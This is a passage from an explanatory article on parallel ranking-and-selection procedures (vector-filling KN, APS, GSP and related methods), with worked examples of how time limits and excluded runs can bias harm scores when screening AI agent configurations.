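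If the evaluator instead starts 1,000 runs of each configuration and waits for all of them to finish, the evaluation also takes one hour, and F's score is about 0.20. The first method produces more results, but most of the extra results come from short, harmless runs. The bias would be in the opposite direction if harmful runs were shorter, for example because agents that fail keep trying for a long time.

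A time limit on each run has a different effect from a deadline for the whole experiment. If the evaluator counts every run and scores it when it ends or reaches the limit, the average is an unbiased estimate of the harm done within that limit. With a limit of 30 minutes, F's correct score is zero, but we can infer little from that score about what F would do for a user who lets it run for an hour.

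### How agent benchmarks treat time-outs

Recent benchmarks handle runs that reach the limit in different ways, and each would affect a harm score differently. Some grade whatever the agent has left behind. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of agents on the benchmark Terminal-Bench, reports that 11.8% of timed-out runs passed when graded this way. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures the speed of agents that operate a computer, likewise grades the agent's actions or the final state at the limit. In risk screening, this method would catch harm that the agent did before time ran out.

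Other benchmarks give no credit for such work. In *TML-Bench* (2026), a test of data-science agents, a run over the time limit counts as a time-out even if the agent has produced a submission file. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) describes tests in which a coding task counts as unresolved if the agent takes more than two hours. This rule is reasonable for measuring useful work, but in a harm test an agent would count as safe because it was slow.

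Excluding time-outs can be even worse. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, allows 3,000 seconds per turn and repeats any interrupted attempt until one run completes cleanly. Suppose an evaluator applied this rule to F with a limit of 50 minutes for the whole run. Every harmful run would time out, and the evaluator would replace it with a harmless one. F would score zero, and readers couldn't tell from the final scores that any runs were missing.

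Excluding runs that hit technical problems can also bias results. The Terminal-Bench analysis leaves out about 27% of runs because of problems such as crashes and provider interruptions. If long runs are more likely to hit such problems, leaving out the affected runs has much the same effect as a time limit.

The choice of time limit can also change the ranking. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, includes tests with half and twice the usual time. Claude Opus did more and scored higher the more time it had, and the order of the models changed with the limit. This was partly because the models planned differently. The Claude models stopped at a set share of whatever limit they were told, while the GPT models worked right up to it. In a separate comparison on five tasks, one long run scored higher than two shorter runs on three tasks and the same on the other two.

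All these benchmarks measure useful work, so they do not show whether harmful runs tend to be longer. The Terminal-Bench analysis suggests that long runs can also be a sign of a weak agent, because the least capable agents timed out more often than they finished with a wrong answer. An evaluator would have to measure the relationship between harm and run length on the harmful tasks themselves. *AgentTime* (2026) offers a suitable design, although it uses ordinary tasks. Its 222 tasks have no built-in time limits, the agent decides when it is done, and a separate process records how long it took.

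If a time limit is necessary, the evaluator can still calculate how much the time-outs could change the score. Suppose 1,000 runs of a configuration include 60 that did harm and 100 that timed out before doing any. Without the limit, between 60 and 160 runs would have done harm, for a harm score between 0.06 and 0.16. This assumes that the limit did not affect how the agent worked, which is doubtful if the agent knew about it. If another configuration leads with a score of 0.12 and no time-outs, the evaluator cannot yet rule out the first one and should test it again with more time.

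## Eliminating candidates while runs are still in progress

Rinott's rule is easy to spread over many processors because the workers can share the runs of each stage and the master compares the means only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues recommend such staged rules when there are no more candidates than processors. When there are many more candidates than processors, it is worthwhile to eliminate some early, so the master has to compare some results while other runs are still in progress.

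KN already compares candidates after every round, but on parallel processors the results arrive out of order, which can bias the means or invalidate the proof of KN's guarantee. Luo and colleagues designed two parallel versions to address this. Vector-filling KN puts the results back into the order in which the runs started before using them. Asymptotic Parallel Selection (APS) uses every finished run but has a weaker guarantee.

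### Vector filling

The master queues runs in rounds, one run per surviving candidate, and stores each score in the place reserved for that run. A round is complete when every survivor's result has arrived. After n₀ complete rounds, the master estimates the variance of the difference between each pair of candidates. From then on, it makes one KN comparison for each complete round, using only the results up to that round.

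Suppose candidates A, B and C survive. The master has results 1 to 42 for A, results 1 to 39 and 41 to 44 for B, and results 1 to 40 for C. Only 39 rounds are complete, so the master cannot use the other eight results yet. When B's run 40 arrives, the master compares all three candidates at round 40. If this eliminates C, rounds 41 and 42 are complete for the two remaining candidates, and the master immediately makes two more comparisons.

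Every comparison uses the numbers KN would have used on one processor. The eliminations and the winner are therefore the same, and KN's PCS guarantee holds without a new proof.

The drawback is that one slow run delays eliminations for the whole list. Suppose 1,000 workers are testing 12,000 AI configurations, and a typical run takes five minutes. If one run takes an hour, the other workers finish about 12,000 runs in that time, or one round. But if only 50 configurations are left, they finish about 240 rounds, and many of those runs may go to configurations that the stored results would already have eliminated.

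Storage can also be a problem. When Luo and colleagues tried vector filling with 10,000 candidates on a personal computer with 4 GB of memory, they sometimes ran out of memory and had to stop. They suggest keeping only running totals for the complete rounds, which would save most of the space. KN also needs a variance for every pair of candidates, or about 50 million for 10,000 candidates.

Hong and colleagues add that the method cannot handle lost results. If a worker fails and its result never arrives, the round stays incomplete. The master could assign a replacement run, but if long runs fail more often than short ones, the replacements would bring back the bias that the method is meant to prevent.

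### APS and the phantom candidate

APS has no fixed order of results, so it needs another way to decide when to compare. In an earlier version, Luo and Hong (2011), in *Large-Scale Ranking and Selection Using Cloud Computing*, left the frequency to the user and warned that comparing after every result would overload the master. APS sets the schedule with a phantom candidate, a dummy entry that takes no time to run. The procedure works as follows:

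1. The master queues one run of each survivor, then the phantom, then the next round in the same way.
2. Workers take the runs in order. For each candidate, the master updates the number of finished runs, the sum of their scores and the sum of the squared scores. It ignores late results from eliminated candidates.
3. When the phantom reaches the front of the queue, it finishes immediately. From round n₀ on, this is the signal to compare all pairs of survivors, using every result that has arrived. The master skips any pair in which one candidate has fewer than n₀ results.
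4. The master removes the waiting runs of eliminated candidates from the queue and continues until one survivor remains.

At the r-th phantom, exactly r runs of each surviving candidate have started, though some may still be in progress. The method saves memory because it stores three numbers per candidate instead of a list of scores.

For candidates i and j, let Nᵢ and Nⱼ be their numbers of finished runs, X̄ᵢ and X̄ⱼ their current means, and Sᵢ² and Sⱼ² their current sample variances. The rule first calculates

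τ = 1 / (Sᵢ²/Nᵢ + Sⱼ²/Nⱼ),

which is one divided by the estimated variance of the difference between the two means. As the runs accumulate, τ grows. APS eliminates candidate i if, for some survivor j,

τ(X̄ᵢ − X̄ⱼ) < min{ 0, −a/δ + (δ/2)τ },

where a = ln((k − 1)/(2α)), as in the known-variance version of KN.

As in KN, the boundaries form a triangle on its side, but the horizontal axis shows τ instead of the number of runs, and the vertical axis shows τ times the difference in means. The boundaries start at a/δ above and below zero, move towards zero with slope δ/2, and meet at τ = 2a/δ². Candidate i is eliminated if the path for the two candidates leaves the triangle through the bottom, and j is eliminated if it leaves through the top.

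The slope δ/2 is a convention. *Speeding Up Paulson’s Procedure for Large-Scale Problem Using Parallel Computing* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes the trade-off in choosing the slope for Paulson's older sequential procedure, which uses the same kind of triangle. A flatter boundary eliminates clearly inferior candidates sooner, but the triangle closes later, so near-ties can take more runs.

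### When a weak candidate goes out

To estimate how long a weak candidate survives, suppose that its mean always trails the best candidate's by exactly D. It then reaches the boundary when

τD = a/δ − (δ/2)τ.

Solving for τ gives

τ = 2a / (δ(δ + 2D)).

If both candidates have n finished runs, then τ = n/(σᵢ² + σⱼ²), and elimination happens after about

n = 2a(σᵢ² + σⱼ²) / (δ(δ + 2D))

runs of each, or after the first stage if that is longer. For equal variances and D = mδ, this is the N/(2m + 1) formula used earlier for KN, but the version with τ also covers unequal variances and unequal numbers of runs.

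With 1,000 candidates, α = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.2 for every candidate, a is 9.21 and the triangle closes after 589 runs of each candidate. A candidate that trails by 0.05 is eliminated after about 196 runs, one that trails by 0.10 after about 118, and one that trails by 0.40 after about 35.

In the example, the rule eliminates a candidate that trails by 0.10 when τ reaches about 1,474. Suppose that, late in the procedure, this candidate has 110 finished runs and the leader has 130. Using all 240 results gives τ = 1,490, so the rule eliminates the candidate. If the rule had to cut the leader's results back to 110, τ would be only 1,375, and the candidate would stay in.

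These times don't account for chance variation in the means. They are also based on only one rival, while the procedure compares each candidate with every survivor. Some survivor has usually had lucky runs, so weak candidates may drop out a little earlier than the formula predicts.

### The Brownian-motion proof

Brownian motion is the continuous version of a random walk. Over a period of length t, it changes by a normally distributed amount with variance t, whatever happened before. A drift adds a steady upward or downward movement.

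The quantity τ(X̄ᵢ − X̄ⱼ) behaves this way if the variances are known and the user fixes the numbers of runs in advance. Its mean is τ times the true difference, and its variance is τ. Hong proved in 2006 that, for normal scores, its whole path has the distribution of a Brownian motion observed at times τ, even when the two candidates have different numbers of runs.

When the best candidate leads a rival by exactly δ, the path has drift δ. Fabian's 1974 result then implies that the path leaves the triangle on the wrong side with probability at most α/(k − 1), as in KN.

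In APS the variances are estimates, and how many runs have finished depends on run times and earlier eliminations. Luo and colleagues therefore prove that the path of APS approaches the ideal one as δ shrinks to zero and the first stage grows. With m workers, a candidate has between r − m and r finished runs at round r. Since r is at least n₀, the unfinished share of those r runs is at most m/n₀, which shrinks to zero as n₀ grows.

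If the variance is finite, the scores of a few missing runs become negligible, even if they are extreme. The largest of r scores grows more slowly than √r, while chance variation in the sum of the scores is of order √r. The variance estimates also approach the true variances. The procedure acts when the paths cross the boundary, so a final step shows that the two paths agree at that moment.

The proof requires n₀ to grow without limit while δ²n₀ goes to zero. The first stage must therefore become long but still be a vanishing share of the maximum number of runs, which grows like 1/δ². Setting n₀ = 1/δ would satisfy both conditions, giving 10 first-stage runs for δ = 0.1 and 100 for δ = 0.01.

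This guarantee is more general than the exact one it replaces. The scores need not be normal, because sums of many independent scores behave like Brownian motion. The processors may differ in speed. But the theorem gives no error bound for any particular δ and n₀. One of the tests below has 96 workers and a first stage of 16 runs, so m/n₀ is 6 and the proof's bound on the missing share is useless.

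In the 2011 version, Luo and Hong stated the ordinary PCS guarantee for a similar rule and referred to Hong's earlier proof. That proof assumes the numbers of runs are fixed in advance, which isn't true when they depend on eliminations. The 2015 paper claims only the weaker asymptotic guarantee.

The proof also assumes that candidates' scores are independent, so APS loses the benefit of shared random inputs. Hong and colleagues note that shared inputs are also hard to use with vector filling, because the workers are not synchronized.

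### Tests on a simulated parallel computer

Luo and colleagues first tested both procedures on a single processor that simulated a parallel computer with its own clock. They used the slippage test with 1,000 candidates described earlier. Run times followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 time units. The table gives averages over 1,000 trials in which scores and run times were independent.

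| Workers | Procedure | Total runs | Time units | Correct selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Vector filling | 352,800 | 8,821,000 | 99.9% |
| 4 | APS | 178,800 | 4,470,000 | 98.6% |
| 48 | Vector filling | 352,900 | 735,800 | 100.0% |
| 48 | APS | 179,200 | 373,300 | 98.1% |
| 96 | Vector filling | 357,800 | 373,200 | 99.8% |
| 96 | APS | 179,200 | 186,700 | 98.2% |

Because APS used about half as many runs, it finished as quickly with 48 workers as vector filling did with 96. The times fell almost exactly in proportion to the number of workers, but the simulated clock did not include the time the master spent on comparisons.

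APS's saving in runs more likely comes from how it handles variance estimates than from the finished runs that vector filling leaves waiting. More workers leave more results waiting, yet vector filling needed hardly more runs with 96 workers than with 4. Vector filling has KN's built-in allowance for a bad first-stage variance estimate, while APS keeps updating its estimates and makes no such allowance. KN's maximum of 1,159 runs per candidate is 1.97 times the known-variance maximum of 589, and the ratio of vector filling's total runs to APS's with 4 workers is the same.

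A user could therefore recover much of the difference without giving up the exact guarantee. With 50 first-stage runs, KN's maximum is about 715 runs per candidate. If vector filling used about 30% of its maximum, as it did in the test, it would need roughly 220,000 runs in total.

### What happens when scores depend on run times

Luo and colleagues repeated the tests with strong positive and negative correlations between score and run time, and the results hardly changed. The lowest proportion of correct selections for APS was 97.8%, with 96 workers and a negative correlation. Differences this small could be due to chance.

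The test was mild, however, because every candidate had the same run-time distribution and the same correlation. Any bias therefore affected all candidates about equally and mostly cancelled out in the comparisons. The long queue also limited the bias until few candidates remained.

AI configurations may differ much more. Configurations F and G from earlier have true harm scores of 0.20 and 0.10. F's harmful runs take an hour, and all other runs take five minutes. Suppose F and G are the last two survivors, and 96 workers have been alternating between them for more than an hour.

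F's runs take 16 minutes on average and G's take 5, so about 73 workers are busy with F at any moment, about 55 of them on runs that will end in harm. When 500 runs of F have started, about 100 of them are going to end in harm, but only about 45 of those have finished. F's score is then about 45 harmful runs out of 427 finished, or 0.11, against 0.10 for G, although the true difference is 0.10. After 5,000 starts, F's score would be about 0.19, so the bias fades, consistent with the theorem, but few evaluators could do that many agent runs.

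Vector filling would avoid this bias by waiting for F's long runs. It seems safer when run time may be related to harm, although yes-or-no results would still need batching.

### The production-line problem on a real server

Luo and colleagues also used APS on the 21,660 production-line designs. They set n₀ = 10 and made 100 trials for each number of workers. A trial took about 243,000 runs on average, or 11 per design, regardless of the number of workers.

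The first stage used 216,600 of these runs, leaving only about 27,000 for the rest of the procedure. Most designs must therefore have been eliminated at the first comparison or soon afterwards. This is because a line cannot produce faster than its slowest station, and 86% of the designs have at least one station with a speed of 3 or less, which keeps their throughput far below the best value of 5.776.

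The number of runs did not depend on the number of workers, but the running time did:

| Workers | Measured minutes | Speed-up | Minutes according to the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 370.5 | 1.0 | 373.3 |
| 4 | 129.4 | 2.9 | 123.6 |
| 8 | 94.4 | 3.9 | 82.0 |
| 16 | 68.3 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 32 | 41.7 | 8.9 | 50.8 |
| 48 | 34.2 | 10.8 | 47.3 |

The last column comes from Amdahl's law, a standard model of parallel computing. It divides a program into a share P that any number of workers can split evenly and a remainder that only one processor can do. If the program takes time T₁ on one worker, it takes

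T₁ × [(1 − P) + P/m]

on m workers. Luo and colleagues fitted this formula to the measured times and obtained 40.4 + 332.9/m minutes. The parallel share is then 332.9/(40.4 + 332.9), or 89.2%.

This figure is only a rough summary. It implies that the speed-up cannot exceed about 9.2 with any number of workers, yet 48 workers achieved 10.8. They finished in 34.2 minutes, less than the 40.4 minutes that the fit assigns to work that cannot be shared. With 4 to 16 workers, the procedure was slower than the fit predicts. The fit looks close overall because the single-worker time is much longer than the others and largely determines the line.

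The speedup still flattens as workers are added. With 48 workers, the speed was less than 11 times that of a single worker.

### The master as a bottleneck

The master processes every result and makes every comparison itself, so adding workers cannot speed up either job. Luo and colleagues roughly estimate that processing one result takes up to 0.1 milliseconds. Results pile up if this is longer than the time of one run divided by the number of workers. In the production-line test, a run took about 92 milliseconds on one worker, so 48 workers returned a result about every 1.9 milliseconds, and the master could keep up. If a run lasted only a third of a millisecond, as in the million-design test by Ni and colleagues, four workers could return results faster than the master can process them.

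For this reason, Zhong and colleagues criticise handing out runs one at a time. Doing so keeps all workers about equally busy but requires a message for every run. Grouping runs into larger tasks reduces the number of messages, but some workers may then finish well before others.

They consider the comparisons the more serious problem. Doubling the number of candidates doubles the runs in a round but roughly quadruples the pairs to compare. For 21,660 designs, the first comparison covers up to 235 million pairs, and for 1,016,127 designs it would cover 516 billion. At an assumed speed of 100 million pairs per second, the master would need 86 minutes to compare the longer list in that round alone. Meanwhile, the workers would have to wait or continue running candidates that the comparison is about to eliminate.

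With AI agents, by contrast, the runs take far longer than the comparisons. With 12,000 configurations, 1,000 workers and ten-minute runs, one round takes two hours. At the same assumed comparison speed, comparing all 72 million pairs would take less than a second, so a single master would be enough.

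## Spreading the comparisons across processors

If a single master compares all 500 billion pairs of a million candidates at the speed assumed earlier, 1,023 workers wait 86 minutes in each round, which wastes nearly 1,500 processor-hours. By comparison, all the runs in Ni and colleagues' test on a million designs took only about 32 processor-hours. Memory is also a problem, because KN's pairwise variances, at eight bytes each, would fill about four terabytes, and the machines in the test had 32 gigabytes each.

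Ni and colleagues therefore have the workers do most of the comparisons. Their Good Selection Procedure (GSP) also uses a different elimination rule, which lets it guarantee good selection no matter how close the best candidates are.

### Comparing within groups

The master divides the candidates into equal groups, one per worker, and each worker compares only the candidates in its own group. With 1,023 workers and 1,016,127 candidates, each group has about 993 candidates and 493,000 pairs. At 100 million pairs per second, a worker needs about five milliseconds for a round. Doubling the number of workers would halve the size of each group and leave each worker with a quarter as many pairs.

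A weak candidate may survive, however, if its group contains no strong one. Each worker therefore also compares its candidates with the leader of every other group, the candidate with the highest sample mean. With 50 candidates and five workers, comparing all pairs would take 1,225 comparisons. Comparing within groups of ten takes 225, and comparing every candidate with the four outside leaders adds 200. For the million designs, the same scheme needs about 1.5 billion comparisons a round, or 0.3% of all pairs.

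Skipping these comparisons prevents few eliminations, because the best candidate is the most likely to eliminate a weak one, and it usually leads its group. The guarantee still holds, because the error allowance already covers comparing the best candidate with all k − 1 rivals, and skipping some of those comparisons only removes chances to eliminate it by mistake.

Sharing every leader overloaded the master, which passes the leaders' results between workers. In *Comparing Message Passing Interface and MapReduce for Large-Scale Parallel Ranking and Selection*, Ni, Ciocan and colleagues (2015) report sharing only the 20 best leaders in the fastest version of their program. That version used 315 million runs on the million designs, while a slower version that shared every leader used 275 million. The limit may explain much of the difference, although the two versions also differed in when they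 made comparisons.

In the fastest version, all comparisons together took 30 seconds of processor time, against 114,000 seconds for the runs.

### Batches and load balancing

GSP also reduces the number of messages by having each worker complete a batch of runs before it reports. The elimination rule uses only the batch's mean, so a message covering 200 runs is the same size as one covering 20.

If c workers run batches of β runs on average, each run takes T_sim seconds and each message T_comm seconds, the master is busy for a share

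ρ = c × T_comm / (β × T_sim)

of the time. Ni and colleagues recommend choosing β to keep ρ at or below 5%. In the million-design test, a run took about 0.36 milliseconds, so with batches of 100 the master received a result roughly every 35 microseconds. Messages took between 1 and 100 microseconds, depending on their size. At 1 microsecond, the master would be busy for 3% of the time, but at 100 it could not keep up. That is probably why the leaders' long records overloaded it. With 1,000 workers and ten-minute agent runs, by contrast, a message after every single run would reach the master only every 0.6 seconds.

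GSP gives candidates different batch sizes. The rule can separate two candidates sooner if the variance of the difference between their means, σᵢ²/nᵢ + σⱼ²/nⱼ, falls quickly. One more run of candidate i lowers this variance by about σᵢ²/nᵢ² and takes Tᵢ seconds. The best division of processor time makes the reduction per second equal for both candidates, so σᵢ²/(nᵢ²Tᵢ) = σⱼ²/(nⱼ²Tⱼ), and the number of runs should be proportional to σ/√T. GSP therefore makes batch sizes proportional to S/√T, using estimates S and T from its early runs, and scales them to average β.

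If two candidates are equally noisy but a run takes 1 minute for one and 16 minutes for the other, the faster one should get four times as many runs. Giving both the same number would take 36% more processor time to reach the same precision. But the gain is often smaller. Configurations F and G from earlier have standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.3 and average run times of 16 and 5 minutes. The formula gives G about a third more runs than F and saves less than 2% of the processor time. An evaluator with similar configurations would lose little by using equal batches and skipping the timing runs.

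(Anyone who codes the procedure should be aware of a likely misprint. Ni, Ciocan and colleagues, in *High Performance Ranking and Selection*, the online companion to the journal article, give the batch size as proportional to S√T, which contradicts the derivation.)

The workers also need independent random numbers. If 1,000 workers started from the same seed, they could produce 1,000 copies of one run. The master therefore gives each worker its own random-number stream, which the worker splits into separate parts, one for each candidate.

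### The Good Selection Procedure

The user chooses δ and the total error rate α, and divides α into α₁ for the elimination stages and α₂ for the final choice. For a 95% guarantee, Ni and colleagues suggest 2.5% for each. The user also sets the number of first-stage runs n₁, the average batch size β, and the maximum number of batches per candidate before the final stage, r̄.

- Stage 0 (optional): The workers make the timing runs, whose scores do not count. The master shuffles the list first, in case slow candidates stand next to each other.
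- Stage 1: The master divides the candidates into groups with about equal expected running time. Each worker runs its candidates n₁ times, calculates their means and variances, and makes a first round of eliminations within its group.
- Stage 2: The master forms new groups with equal numbers of survivors. Whenever a worker is free, it checks whether all candidates in its group have finished their next batch. If so, it compares them with each other and with the shared leaders. If not, it runs a batch of the next survivor on the master's list, which may belong to another group. The stage ends when one candidate is left or every worker has compared r̄ batches.
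- Stage 3: If several candidates survive, each gets the total of (hSᵢ/δ)² runs that Rinott's rule requires, unless it already has more. The procedure then picks the highest mean over all runs since Stage 1.

The elimination rule uses the same quantity τ as APS, which is one divided by the estimated variance of the difference between two means. Write τ(r) for its value after r batches. Candidate i goes out after batch r if, for some candidate j that the worker compares it with,

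τ(r)(X̄ᵢ − X̄ⱼ) < −a, where a = η√((n₁ − 1)τ(r̄)).

The constant η depends on k, n₁ and α₁. Unlike the triangular boundaries of APS, the boundary a stays constant across batches. The tolerated lag between the means still shrinks, because τ(r) grows. The rule does not contain δ.

For example, with 1,000 candidates, a standard deviation of 0.2, n₁ = 50 and up to five batches of 30, η is about 0.70, τ(r̄) is 2,500 and a is 245. A candidate that survives Stage 2 has had 200 runs. After the first 50 runs, the rule eliminates a candidate whose mean lags another's by more than 0.39. This threshold falls to 0.18 after 110 runs and 0.10 after 200. Candidates closer than that usually reach Stage 3. If δ = 0.05 and h = 4.5, each of them then needs (4.5 × 0.2/0.05)² = 324 runs in total, or 124 more.

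Planning more batches increases a, so the rule takes longer to eliminate the worst candidates. If the user let Stage 2 continue to 800 runs, a would double, and after 50 runs a candidate could lag by up to 0.78 instead of 0.39 without being eliminated. With the extra runs, however, the rule could eliminate candidates that lag by only 0.05. Ni and colleagues advise limiting the elimination stages to 20% of the total runs that Rinott's rule would need.

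### Why GSP needs no gap at the top

Unlike KN and APS, GSP assumes only that the best candidate is no worse than its rivals. Its hardest case is therefore an exact tie, in which τ times the difference in means behaves like a Brownian motion without drift.

For such a path, the reflection principle gives the probability of reaching −a by time t. Once the path reaches −a, it is equally likely to be above or below that level at time t. The probability of reaching −a is therefore twice the probability of being below it at time t, or 2Φ̄(a/√t), where Φ̄ is the upper tail probability of the normal distribution. A path without drift eventually crosses any fixed level, so the guarantee depends on ending Stage 2 after r̄ batches.

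If the variance estimates were exact, a/√t at the end of Stage 2 would be η√(n₁ − 1) for every pair. To allow for errors in the estimates, η is the solution of

E[2Φ̄(η√R)] = 1 − (1 − α₁)^(1/(k−1)),

where R is the smaller of two independent chi-squared variables with n₁ − 1 degrees of freedom. The left side averages the probability of a mistake over possible variance estimates, taking the less favourable of the two each time. The right side is the error allowed for one rival, which is about 1 in 39,500 for 1,000 candidates and α₁ = 0.025. In the example, this protection makes the boundary about 15% wider than it would be with known variances.

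The best candidate survives each rival with probability at least (1 − α₁)^(1/(k−1)), and multiplying this over k − 1 rivals gives 1 − α₁. The comparisons are not independent, because they share the best candidate's runs. When those runs turn out well, the best candidate tends to survive all its rivals, so the probability that it survives them all is at least as large as the product.

This argument also makes it safe to skip comparisons in GSP. In KN, the path between two candidates may first leave the triangle through the top, which eliminates the weaker one. If no worker checks then, the path could later come back and leave through the bottom, which would eliminate the better one. KN's proof covers only the first exit, so a worker that starts using a new leader must go back through all of the leader's earlier results. GSP's bound covers every dip below −a up to the end of Stage 2, so a worker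 can start with the current batch.

For the final stage, a 1995 theorem by Nelson and Matejcik guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α₂, no rival's sample mean minus the best candidate's exceeds the true difference by δ or more. If the best candidate has survived and another finishes with a higher sample mean, the winner's true mean is therefore less than δ below the best. The procedure can fail only if it eliminates the best candidate earlier or if this bound fails, so the total risk is at most α₁ + α₂. The chains of small losses that KN's proof cannot exclude are not a problem here, because the best candidate is still present for the final choice.

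The survivors are chosen for their good earlier results, not fixed in advance, so Ni and colleagues prove the final step in the companion paper by imagining that all k candidates receive Rinott's number of runs. This argument requires an h calculated for all k candidates, but the 2015 version of the procedure calculates h for the survivors only. With known variances, an h for a million candidates would require about 2.5 times as many runs per survivor as an h for 100. A user who wants the proof to apply exactly should use the larger h.

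The whole guarantee assumes normally distributed scores and independent candidates, so GSP cannot benefit from shared random inputs.

### How η grows with the list

Ni and colleagues show that η grows as k^(1/(n₁−1)). With n₁ = 50, the exponent is 1/49, so making the list 1,000 times longer multiplies k^(1/49) by only 1.15. They therefore expect the total number of runs to grow roughly in proportion to the number of candidates.

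However, the 15% comes from a simplified bound that is accurate only when η is much larger than 1. Their closer bound on the left side of the equation for η is, with n₁ = 50,

0.2315 / (η(1 + η²)²⁴).

The simple rate comes from replacing 1 + η² with η², which is a poor approximation here because η is below 1. The closer bound gives η = 0.70 for 1,000 candidates and 0.98 for a million, a rise of 40%.

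In the example above, the lags that lead to elimination would rise from 0.39, 0.18 and 0.10 to 0.55, 0.25 and 0.14. The user would have to run Stage 2 about twice as long to bring the last lag back to 0.10. Over the same range, KN's maximum number of runs per candidate rises by 75% even with known variances. GSP is therefore still subject to the logarithmic growth described earlier, although doubling the runs per candidate is modest for a list 1,000 times longer.

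In Ni and colleagues' tests with δ = 0.1, GSP used about 175 runs per candidate on lists of 3,249 and 57,624 designs and about 315 on the list of 1,016,127. These figures do not isolate the effect of list length, because the lists differed in other ways. For instance, results were noisier on the list of 57,624 than on the shortest.

### The two procedures behind GSP

GSP combines two earlier procedures that its designers had compared. NHH, named after Ni, Hunter and Henderson, divides the comparisons among workers as GSP does but eliminates candidates until one is left. It uses a triangle like the one in APS, made larger to allow for errors in the first-stage variances, and guarantees only PCS. NSGSp, named after Nelson, Swann, Goldsman and Song, is a parallel form of their combined method from 2001, which eliminates candidates only once before it applies Rinott's rule.

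Ni, Henderson and Hunter (2014), in *A Comparison of Two Parallel Ranking and Selection Procedures*, estimated how many runs each procedure needs to rule out candidate i. NSGSp needs a number proportional to σᵢ²/δ², unless the candidate is eliminated after the first stage. NHH needs a number proportional to (σᵢ² + σᵢσ_b)/(δD), where D is the candidate's distance from the best and σ_b is the best candidate's standard deviation. This holds when D is well above δ. Halving δ therefore quadruples the runs under NSGSp but only doubles them under NHH.

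Their tests on the production-line problem, averaged over 20 trials on 64 processors, fit this pattern. When δ fell from 0.1 to 0.01 with 57,624 designs, the number of runs rose from 22 million to 1.6 billion for NSGSp, but only from 30 million to 92 million for NHH.

NHH needs many runs to separate candidates that are nearly equal. GSP stops eliminating candidates before this takes too many runs, then uses Rinott's rule to choose among the rest. It sends fewer candidates to that final stage than NSGSp does.

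### Tests with up to a million designs

Ni and colleagues then ran all three procedures on the same problem, using 64 processors for the two shorter lists and 1,024 for the longest.

| Designs | δ | GSP | NHH | NSGSp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,249 | 0.01 | 2.3 million runs, 14 s | 2.5 million, 14 s | 13 million, 120 s |
| 3,249 | 0.1 | 0.57 million, 3.4 s | 0.44 million, 2.6 s | 0.48 million, 3.4 s |
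| 57,624 | 0.01 | 130 million, 720 s | 89 million, 520 s | 1.6 billion, 11,000 s |
| 57,624 | 0.1 | 10 million, 60 s | 12 million, 71 s | 23 million, 150 s |
| 1,016,127 | 0.1 | 320 million, 260 s | 430 million, 1,000 s | 1.9 billion, 1,400 s |

GSP needed the fewest runs on the longest list, about a quarter fewer than NHH and a sixth as many as NSGSp. But NHH needed the fewest in two of the five settings. On the shortest list with δ = 0.1, GSP needed the most runs of the three. With 57,624 designs and δ = 0.01, GSP used almost 50% more runs than NHH, probably because Rinott's rule requires so many runs when δ is small.

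Each entry is a single trial, so small differences, such as 2.3 million against 2.5 million runs, mean little. The fivefold to twelvefold savings over NSGSp in three of the settings are much too large to be due to chance. Ni and colleagues explain that they ran only one trial because results varied little between trials on smaller problems and repeating the large ones would have used too much computer time.

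The times are less reliable than the run counts. In a separate test without the timing stage, GSP again used about 320 million runs on the longest list but finished in 123 seconds instead of 260. In 2014, NHH had taken only 324 seconds on the same list with the same number of processors, although it used 720 million runs. The settings were not identical, but time depends on more than the number of runs, so GSP's fourfold speed advantage over NHH may not hold elsewhere.

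The tests also do not measure accuracy. Ni and colleagues wrote in 2014 that estimating the probability of correct selection at this scale would take too many trials, and they relied on the proofs and on earlier tests with small problems. The comparison of computation also favours NHH somewhat, because GSP's guarantee covers problems with ties for the best configuration and NHH's does not.

The production-line problem suits early elimination because, in the longest list, the best design has a throughput of 41.66 and half the designs are below 13.2. An AI evaluator may have many configurations with similar harm scores, in which case the final stage would take most of the computing time. Suppose F and G both reach it, with δ = 0.05 and h = 5. F needs (5 × 0.4/0.05)² = 1,600 runs and G needs 900. At their average run times, these two alone would take about 500 hours of worker time.

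### MPI and Hadoop

The times above come from a program written with the Message Passing Interface (MPI), a standard way for processors to exchange messages. The programmer decides what each processor sends and when, so a worker can start its next batch without waiting for the others. All workers wait for each other only at the end of a stage.

Ni and colleagues wrote a second version for Hadoop, a widely used system for processing large data sets on many machines. Hadoop follows a scheme called MapReduce, which alternates between map and reduce phases. In this version, each map task runs a batch of simulations of one candidate, and each reduce task compares the candidates in one group. Hadoop handles all the messages, but no reduce task can start its work until every map task has finished, and the next map phase has to wait for the comparisons.

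The table compares the two versions, each without the timing stage and with δ = 0.1. Utilization is the share of total processor time spent on runs.

| Designs | Average batch | MPI time | MPI utilization | Hadoop time | Hadoop utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,249 | 100 | 3.0 s | 94% | 458 s | 1.2% |
| 3,249 | 200 | 4.1 s | 95% | 277 s | 2.3% |
| 57,624 | 100 | 53 s | 98% | 545 s | 15% |
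| 57,624 | 200 | 75 s | 98% | 406 s | 27% |
| 1,016,127 | 100 | 123 s | 91% | 1,250 s | 12% |
| 1,016,127 | 200 | 141 s | 97% | 812 s | 23% |

MPI was about 150 times faster in the first row and almost six times faster in the last. Part of the difference comes from the languages, since the MPI version is in C++ and the Hadoop version is in Java. But most of Hadoop's time went into overhead. Between phases, Hadoop sorts the results and sends them to the right tasks. It also writes them to disk and reads them back, because workers keep nothing in memory.

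The results for 3,249 designs give a rough estimate of this overhead. The procedure takes up to 15 map-and-reduce steps with batches of 200 and up to 25 with batches of 100. If both tests used all their steps, the overhead was about 18 seconds per step in each. The simulation runs themselves would have taken 5 or 6 seconds in total if divided evenly among all processors.

Larger batches reduce the number of steps, which helped Hadoop. They hurt MPI because a weak candidate must finish a larger batch before the next comparison can eliminate it. On the longest list, MPI's total rose from 315 million to 383 million runs.

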